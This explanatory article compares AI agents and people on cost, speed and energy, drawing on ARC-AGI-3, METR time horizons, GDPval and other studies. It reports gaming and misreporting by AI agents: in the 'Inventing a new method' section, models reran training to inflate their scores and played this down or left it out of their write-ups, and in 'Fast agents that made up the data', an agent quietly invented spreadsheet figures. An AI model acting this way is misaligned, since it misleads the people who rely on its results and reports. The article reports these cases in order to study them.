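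ARC Prize also gives a much lower estimate of the human cost, based on the brain's energy alone. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents a session, or 0.067 cents a game. This is a worse comparison with AI, although ARC Prize calls it a closer one. OpenAI's price has to help pay for chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, while the estimate for the brain covers only energy, and nobody could hire a person for that amount. Dividing one by the other would make Astra about 500,000 times as expensive as a person, mostly because the two figures include different things.

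AI can play these games for much less than Astra costs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. It ran a freely available model on one graphics processor for nine hours, without internet access. If renting the processor cost $3 an hour, the whole run would cost $27, less than a tenth of what Astra cost for a single game. Frieder achieved this partly by compressing the model and training it for the task, so the $27 leaves out a good deal of development work. The system scored well below Astra but above the competition's winner, the company Tufa Labs, which scored 72.56% according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

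## Does AI do the same work for less money?

GPT-6 Astra cost about ten times as much as people for each ARC-AGI-3 game it solved. On software tasks, AI is usually cheaper than people. When an AI agent completes a programming task near the limit of its ability, it typically costs about 3% as much as a human engineer. In a 2026 test on a research problem that people had already worked on for two years, agents were better value only for budgets up to about $3,300.

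Thompson (2026) argues in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that a firm will replace a person with AI once AI is cheaper, and that a successful demonstration is not enough to make the firm switch.

### Why a score needs a budget

An agent can often buy a higher score by reasoning for longer, running more experiments, or making several attempts and keeping the best. People also do better with more time, and their time costs money. A score-cost curve plots the score that a person or an AI system reaches against the amount spent on the attempt. A single benchmark score is one point on that curve. Here is an example with invented numbers:

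| Budget | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 40 | 5 |
| $1,000 | 55 | 45 |
| $10,000 | 60 | 85 |

With $100 each, the agent scores eight times as high as the person, but with $10,000 each, the person is well ahead. A report that compared the agent's score at $10,000 with the person's at $1,000 would instead show the agent ahead, 60 to 45.

RE-Bench, which the nonprofit evaluator METR released in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Which group did better depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick early progress but gained little from extra time.

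Those agents are now two years out of date, so the crossing point has surely moved. It also depends on whether the two sides are given equal hours or equal dollars. This comparison gave them equal hours, but an hour of an agent's work cost much less than an hour of an expert's. With equal dollars, the agents would have had more hours and stayed ahead for longer.

### Time horizon and cost per success

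METR also devised the best-known measure of AI ability in terms of human effort, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a task takes humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

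For example, if the curve shows that an agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task, the agent's 50% time horizon is two hours. This is because the curve is symmetrical in multiples of time, and two hours is four times half an hour and a quarter of eight hours. The agent itself may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November 2026 update put the best models' horizon at about one human work week, with the doubling time down to 3.6 months.

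A time horizon doesn't include a price. METR lets agents spend until more spending would hardly help, so two models with the same horizon may cost very different amounts to run. A simple way to add the price is to calculate the cost per success:

cost per success = cost of one attempt / probability of success

If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 25% of the time, each success costs $40 on average. A model that costs $4 per attempt but succeeds only 5% of the time is more expensive, at $80 per success.

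The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which often isn't true. GPT-5 has a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Take 120 such tasks at $10 an attempt, and assume that the agent has an even chance on the 40 mixed ones. If a company retries every failure, each round of solutions costs more than the last:

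| Round | Attempts | New solutions | Cost per new solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | $20 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | $60 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | $100 |

Retrying will not solve the 40 tasks that the agent always fails. The company also has to pay to check which attempts failed.

A price comparison is fair only if the AI's work is as good as the person's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's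 and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR's human times may also make people look more expensive than they are. Its contractors start each task without knowing the project, so an employee who knows it would often finish sooner and cost less.

### When people become the better buy

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

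Suppose a programmer makes a program 1% faster for every $1,000 of work. An agent makes it 3% faster for $800 and then finds no further improvements. The programmer needs $3,000 to match the agent, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With a budget of $6,000, the programmer would make the program 6% faster, and the agent would still be at 3%. Running the agent again probably wouldn't add another 3%, because it would mostly find the same improvements.

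The company could also spend $800 on the agent and then pay the programmer to continue. It would save $2,200, as long as the agent's work didn't make the remaining improvements harder to find. If agents ever outperform people at every budget, the curves will not cross and there will no longer be an expenditure horizon.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

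To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their improvements. These took about 140 hours and added up to a 9.8% speed-up, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate from the code how much work each record took, then raised those estimates because they were lower than what the contestants reported. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

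The true cost could be much higher. METR's interview notes record about 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year on general thinking and discussion, though its summary mentions only "several days". That is about 28 hours for each of the contestant's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours METR counted for each of the six improvements. The estimate also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contestants borrowed.

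METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including on GPUs. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. Training time varies by chance between runs, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast only by chance.

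The other four models made real gains, with expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have bought a speed-up of about 4%.

Some of the real gains were of little use. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's was worth adopting. The maintainer rejected one change that stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target score. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the agents' work as adjusting settings, which is less likely to help with other models.

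The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake the agents almost immediately, but at $10,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8 is the better buy for any budget METR tested. The $14,400 figure is larger than the budget for a run, so it seems to be based on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress.

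The agents also spent money inefficiently. Each had 32 GPUs available throughout, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient setup would lower their costs but probably not change the horizons much, because the agents' progress had slowed sharply. A person needs about $3,300 to match a 1.3% speed-up, whether the agent spent $3,000 or $300 to reach it.

METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or any later model, so these horizons probably understate what the best agents can do now. The study also left out people working with AI, as many researchers now do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used AI to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so it doesn't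 show how much time either model saved compared with working without AI.

### Inventing a new method

Epoch AI tested newer models on a harder kind of research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the human researchers' paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments and no internet access.

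On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training slower, and some of its gain came from repeated runs that the task did not allow. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, although their records show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

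Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method. Neither model fully matched the original result, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too.

Owen and Bye don't say what the human method cost to develop, so we can't compare its score and cost with the agents' or conclude that people are cheaper. If an hour of GPU time costs $3, each agent's experiments cost $9,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that would pay for 60 hours of a researcher's time, and inventing and testing a new training method may well take longer.

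New ideas take people a lot of work too. METR estimated that, in the NanoGPT contest, an original change took about eight times as much human work per 1% speed-up as one copied from existing research.

### Are agents getting more expensive compared with people?

Agents have cost more to run as they have taken on longer tasks, but a person would also charge more for a longer task. AI becomes more expensive relative to people only if its cost per task grows faster than its time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, for example, it grows about tenfold in a year, so the cost of a task at the horizon could also grow tenfold and AI would still cost the same fraction of the human price.

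The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this may be happening. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), he uses a METR chart that plots the time horizon a model reaches against the amount it is allowed to spend on each task. He divides that amount by the horizon, again measured in hours of human working time, to get an hourly cost. If a model needs $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon, its hourly cost is $10. On the same chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour.

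Ord calls the point where a model's hourly cost is lowest its sweet spot. At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3. The hourly cost is far higher on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its horizon began to level off, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At that rate, o3 would cost $525 for a task that an engineer would do for $180, and it would fail half of the time.

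Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that new abilities will at first be too expensive to use. But Ord warned that the costs for OpenAI's models looked suspiciously high. METR had estimated them from the price of o1, an earlier model, so the true figures could be several times lower.

A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong reached the opposite conclusion using METR's records of individual runs. It divided the cost of each successful run on tasks close to the model's time horizon by the cost of having a person do the same work. For recent leading models, a run typically cost about 3% as much as a person, or $3.60 for work that would take an engineer an hour and cost $120. The percentage was no higher for newer models than for older ones.

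The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord divides a budget cap by the horizon, while the reply uses what successful runs cost. A high cap lets an agent finish some very long tasks. Those successes raise the fitted curve and lengthen the horizon, but the horizon stays much shorter than those tasks. Ord's method therefore divides a budget large enough for a task of four hours or more by a horizon of perhaps two hours.

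GPT-5 needed a cap of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of between one and two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29. According to the reply's calculations, Ord's method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

The reply's method is better for finding what completed work costs, since a company pays for what an agent uses, not the most it could have used. Ord's figures are closer to the budget a company must be willing to risk on each task to get a model's full horizon.

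But the 3% figure covers only tasks that the agent completed. The reply's author acknowledges that agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, and this selection effect makes AI look cheaper than it would be on all the work. Suppose an engineer charges $240 for a two-hour task, while an agent spends 3% of that, or $7.20, and succeeds half of the time. If a company tries the agent first and gives its failures to the engineer, the average cost per task is:

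$7.20 + 0.5 × $240 = $127.20

The company saves 47%, not 97%. Even the 47% assumes that the company can spot failures for free and that failed attempts cost no more than successful ones. In the reply, including failures raised costs noticeably for OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, but changed them little for most other models.

The selection effect matters less for the trend, unless it has become stronger in newer models. The reply also tested the trend by estimating the longest task that each model could complete half of the time without spending more than a set fraction of the human cost. This horizon doubled about every three months with a limit of one quarter, and about as fast with a limit of one thirty-second. Rising spending relative to human cost therefore does not seem to explain the progress on METR's tasks.

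Errors in the time horizons directly affect Ord's hourly costs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error alone could put o3's cost of $350 an hour anywhere from about $150 to $800. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

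Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans may also not be equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A change in hourly cost may therefore partly reflect which of these ranges a model has reached.

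Even if Ord is right about new models, high prices may not last long. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, estimates that a given level of AI ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. If prices on METR's tasks fell that fast, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the engineer's $120 in about four months.

Some companies nevertheless spend more on AI than on staff. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, who said of his team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". A large total bill doesn't show that each task was expensive, because an engineer can run several agents at once, including on work that the company would never have paid a person to do.

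To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run old and new models in the same harness, with several budgets fixed in advance, and publish the cost of every run, including failures. They would also have to give agents much more money on the tasks they failed, to learn which ones they could solve with a larger budget. METR's existing records don't allow this. Its harnesses differ between models, and the data give only the total number of tokens for each run, although companies charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Researchers would also need to count the time people spend on failed attempts, because METR's human times come mostly from people who succeeded and leave out the hours others spent before failing.

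## Is AI faster once checking and redoing are counted?

AI models can write a report or build a spreadsheet about a hundred times as fast as a professional. Someone then has to check the result, and redo it if it isn't good enough. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as professionals before counting that extra work, but only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast after counting it. In a trial the same year, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. Newer models probably save more time, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

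### Delay, completion time and volume

An AI system's speed can mean the delay before it responds, the time it takes to complete a task, or the amount of work all its copies do in an hour. Suppose a system starts to answer after two seconds and completes a report in five minutes. A thousand copies would write 12,000 reports an hour. If a person needs two hours to check each report, checking one hour's output would take 24,000 hours of staff time. A company using the system would get usable reports only as fast as its staff could check them.

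AI companies can trade delay against volume through batching, which means serving many requests at once on the same chip. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training, from memory. If the chip is working on 50 users' requests together, it can read the parameters once for all 50. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, describes the energy used per token with a simple formula:

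E = (mb + k) / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to read the parameters, and m is the extra energy that each request adds. With invented values of 100 for k and 1 for m, the formula gives:

| Requests in the batch | Energy per token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 |

The cost per answer falls in much the same way, because more users share the chip. But a larger batch requires more calculation before anyone gets the next token, so each user waits longer. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 saves little energy in this example and still adds to the wait.

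A long wait rules out some uses. People talk at about 200 words a minute, and a word is about two tokens, so a voice assistant has to produce a token roughly every 0.15 seconds to keep up. A car on a highway travels about 15 meters in half a second, so its computer can't delay a braking decision until other requests arrive. For a company that wants 10,000 documents summarized by morning, the wait for each token doesn't matter, so large batches make sense.

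A comparison with people should take the AI's price and delay from the same setting, since the two trade off against each other. Olin-Ammentorp notes that the human brain responds quickly and efficiently without batching, although it can't handle many separate requests at once.

### How long AI had at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives its contestants, mostly high school students, two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. They solved one within minutes but took up to three days on the others, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Three days is eight times the nine hours contestants get for the whole exam. People had translated the problems into formal mathematical language before the systems started.

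At the 2025 maths Olympiad, Google's Gemini model worked from the original wording of the problems and finished within the time limit. Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). In 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) both reported perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their answers within a set period, but it doesn't say how long that period was.

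The improvement from three days to four and a half hours is real, but an AI system can do more work than a contestant in the same time. A company could run a thousand copies of a model for four and a half hours each, a total of 4,500 hours of work, and submit the best answer. AFP (2025) reported that the organizers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used in 2025, or whether people had helped. The times also leave out the hours that expert graders spent reading the proofs afterwards, for both the AI and the contestants.

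### GDPval's calculation, step by step

Office work has no official graders, so the customer or employer has to check it. GDPval tests AI on this kind of work. OpenAI picked 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and real estate agents, from nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The published results cover 220 of them.

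For each task, other experts in the occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The judgments were partly a matter of taste, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

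Patwardhan and colleagues could time only OpenAI's models, because completion times weren't available for the version of Claude that handled files best. A professional took 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times as fast. It cost about 76 cents per task, while the professional cost $361, or 474 times as much.

The widely repeated claim that AI is a hundred times faster comes from those figures. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the claim with a warning that it covers only the model's running time and price. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, still had the claim on its page about the benchmark in June 2026.

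The more realistic calculation has an expert try GPT-5 once, check the result, and do the task from scratch if the result is worse than a professional's. Checking took 109 minutes on average. Graders preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time, so the expert has to redo the other 61%. The average time per task is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

When checking and redoing are counted, an expert with GPT-5 takes 360 minutes per task and an expert alone takes 404, so the expert with GPT-5 is 1.12 times as fast. The 44 minutes saved are about 11% of the almost 400 minutes that GPT-5 would have saved by itself. The cost advantage falls from 474 times to 1.18 times.

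The expert could instead keep asking GPT-5 for new versions until one is good enough. If every version has a 39% chance, this takes an average of (4.5 + 109) / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working alone. Assuming equal chances made retries look too cheap in the calculation of cost per success. Patwardhan and colleagues think it makes them look too slow here, because an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and check later versions more quickly.

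This table shows how many times as fast each model was than an expert working alone:

| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Model alone | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Ranking the models by running time alone reverses their order once checking and redoing are counted. GPT-4o was the fastest, but so much of its work needed redoing that an expert who used it would have finished later than one who worked without it. At these checking times, a model saves time only if its work is good enough in more than about 28% of cases. Making a model faster hardly helps, since even if GPT-5 had answered instantly, its overall speedup would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14.

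### Is the calculation too hard on AI?

OpenAI measured the 109-minute checking time with software that recorded how long graders took when they first saw a task. But the graders were ranking at least two pieces of work, so someone who only had to approve the AI's version might need less time.

The time for redoing work rests on the assumption, probably a harsh one, that any work no better than a professional's is useless. When OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated only about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that share of the 61%, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, and GPT-5 would make the expert 2.2 times as fast.

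Other omissions favor the AI. GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions, which someone in an ordinary office would have to spend time writing. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to less than half their length. The calculation also leaves out losses from errors that nobody catches. But it omits the time a supervisor would spend checking a professional's work too, and counting that time would make the AI look better.

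Newer models produce much better work. Patwardhan and colleagues' later poster on *GDPval* reports that the top model matched or beat professionals in about 74% of comparisons. If that model took as long as GPT-5, and the expert accepted ties, the time per task would be:

4.5 + 109 + 0.26 × 404 ≈ 219 minutes

That is 1.85 times as fast as working alone, but the model might well take longer than GPT-5. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times don't include any checking. At 40 minutes per task, the speedup would fall from 1.85 to about 1.6 times.

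Even if the model's work were always good enough, the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast if checking it still took 109 minutes. Most of any further gain would have to come from checking faster, or from trusting the model enough to check only some of its work.

### Fast agents that made up the data

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, which included analyzing data, writing, and designing a logo. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, and ran four agents. On tasks that both groups completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate.

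The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some failures were hard to notice. One agent couldn't read the numbers in pictures of bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented ones without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given and searched the web for other versions instead. To catch the invented numbers, someone would have to compare the spreadsheet with every bill, which is most of the original task.

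The 88.3% time saving excludes checking. If checking took 27% as long as doing the task, as in GDPval, and half of the agents' results had to be redone, the time saved would fall from 88% to about 11%.

The study did include checking time when freelancers chose to use AI. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and fixing the results. But only about a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI, and someone handed over the whole task in only about three. The people who did so also tended to know less about the task, so the 17.7% is weak evidence of AI's effect on speed.

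### Experienced programmers with and without AI

A randomized trial avoids that problem because chance decides which tasks people do with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, conducted for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers in effect flipped a coin to decide whether the programmer could use AI.

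The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, it made them 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

The programmers' reported times in this trial included reviewing the AI's code and making any changes a colleague asked for, but not the colleague's own time. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work and 4% waiting for it. They accepted less than 44% of what it produced. The slowdown may not apply to other programmers, because those in the trial knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.

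The trial is also old. Its programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 METR reported that AI had cut working time by 18% for ten returning programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours alone and two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

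Surveys suggest much larger gains. In one that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. These estimates are of value rather than time, and the first trial is a good reason to distrust them. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Measuring time has become harder because programmers now often start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour alone and an hour and a half with agents, but with agents the programmer can run three tasks at once. The programmer then completes two tasks an hour instead of one. A trial that timed each task from start to finish would find that AI slows this programmer down, even though it doubles their output.

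## Does AI use more energy than a person for the same task?

A language model uses about as much energy to write a short answer as a human brain uses in a minute, and most people would take longer than that to write it. A coding agent may use as much energy on one task as a brain uses in a working day. Running three agents at once may save a programmer time, but all three use electricity. The comparison also depends on whether the person's energy use includes only the brain or also the rest of the body, a laptop and home heating.

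### Power is not energy

Comparisons of AI and people often set the brain's 20 watts against the huge consumption of a data center. But watts measure power, which is the rate at which something uses energy. The energy that a task takes also depends on time:

energy = power × time

A brain running at 20 watts uses 20 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts, five million times as much, and answers 200 million requests an hour. Each request then takes 0.5 Wh, which a brain uses in 90 seconds.

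### What an energy figure includes

Two accurate measurements of the same AI system's energy use can differ because they count different equipment. For example, Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median text request to its Gemini app, but 0.10 Wh when it counted only the chips running the model.

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses to do a task. The database records whether each estimate includes:

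- the specialized chips that run the model
- the rest of the server, such as memory and ordinary processors
- spare machines that sit idle until demand rises
- cooling and other needs of the building
- the manufacture of the hardware

To make the estimates comparable, Bahi adjusts them to cover the servers and the building, but not idle machines or manufacturing. An estimate that covers only the specialized chips, for instance, is multiplied by 1.72. None of the figures includes training.

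The last column of this table converts Bahi's figures into the time a 20-watt brain takes to use the same energy. A reasoning answer is one the model gives after writing a long chain of hidden working.

| Task | Energy (range) | Equivalent brain time (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute (30 seconds to 3 minutes) |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 14 minutes (3 minutes to 1.7 hours) |
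| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | 7.5 hours (3 to 14.5 hours) |

The evidence for the first figure is fairly good. Five estimates for ordinary chat systems, including one measured by Google and three modeled by separate groups, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The evidence for the reasoning figure is weaker because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modeling study.

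The agent figure is even less reliable, because it is one analyst's estimate from usage logs rather than measured electricity. Agents reread their earlier work many times, and no company has disclosed how much energy that takes. The database has two estimates for a whole session with a coding agent, 41 Wh and 600 Wh.

### The 3 Wh estimate

In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh, which is about as much energy as a human brain uses in nine minutes. Later estimates for a typical request are about a tenth of that. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues put the median for large models at 0.31 Wh in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025). They call the 3 Wh figure outdated because it was based on chips running without batching or the efficient software that companies use. They found that widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times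 too high for similar reasons.

Oviedo and colleagues work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low figures, but outside researchers have reached similar ones. Some of the drop in estimates may reflect more efficient systems rather than corrected errors. Google says it cut the energy of its median text request by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, so the 3 Wh estimate may have been more accurate in 2023 than it looks now.

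The old figure of 3 Wh is now too low for many requests. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh for answers with a median length of 5,000 tokens, which are common with reasoning models. Replacing 3 Wh with 0.3 Wh for every use of AI would therefore badly underestimate the energy used by harder requests.

### Energy per word and per operation

In a 2025 review for Argonne National Laboratory, Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy that people and language models use per word. One watt is one joule per second, so at a normal talking speed the brain uses:

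20 watts × 60 seconds / 200 words = 6 joules per word

The brain also sees, hears and keeps the body running during that minute. The review counts the energy for all of this as part of producing the words because a person can't switch those functions off. For AI, it doubled the measured energy per token of 12 language models to get the energy per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

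That result depends on batching and on counting only the energy used by the graphics processors. Bahi's figure for a short chat answer includes more than the processors and describes large commercial models. It works out to 1,224 joules for 250 to 500 tokens, or about 5 to 10 joules per word. By that measure, AI has no clear advantage over a person talking, but it has a large advantage over a person writing 300 words an hour, whose brain uses 240 joules per word.

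Speech may also be a poor measure of thought, so Olin-Ammentorp made a second comparison from the bottom up. The brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and an average cell fires 0.7 times a second. Using the lower number of synapses, the brain performs:

100 trillion × 0.7 / 20 watts = 3.5 trillion operations per joule

With the higher number, it performs 35 trillion. Most of the 170 AI chips in the review fall below even the lower figure, although some that work with less precise numbers reach or exceed it. If current trends continue, chips could catch up within about a decade.

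AI can use more energy than the brain per operation but less per word, because a language model performs far fewer operations for each word. In the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word, the brain performs at least 21 trillion synaptic operations by this estimate. A model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion multiplications for two tokens. But Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that equating a synapse's chemical signal with a multiplication is a drastic simplification. Energy per word is the more useful comparison because words are the output people want.

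### Energy per correct answer

Words are only useful if the answer is right, so *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) recommends dividing an AI system's energy use by the number of goals it achieves, much like cost per success. In its tests, one model finished every task but succeeded on only 76%. If each attempt had used 10 Wh, each success would have taken about 13 Wh.

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 freely available models on questions that included problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Among models that solved more than 80% of the AIME problems, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh. These figures cover only the graphics processors, and including the rest of the system would raise the range to roughly 2.6 to 85 Wh.

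A contestant's brain uses 60 Wh during the three hours allowed for 15 problems, so a contestant who solves five uses 12 Wh per correct answer. The most efficient models use much less, and the least efficient use several times as much.

An AI model can score higher without using more energy. Yang and Armour compared models and settings across seven benchmarks and found that, for most of them, another option did better on score or energy without doing worse on the other. The options that were outperformed in this way typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as necessary. Turning on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its energy use by about 3.7 on average, and the improvement in score varied widely between model families.

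### Energy per hour of work saved

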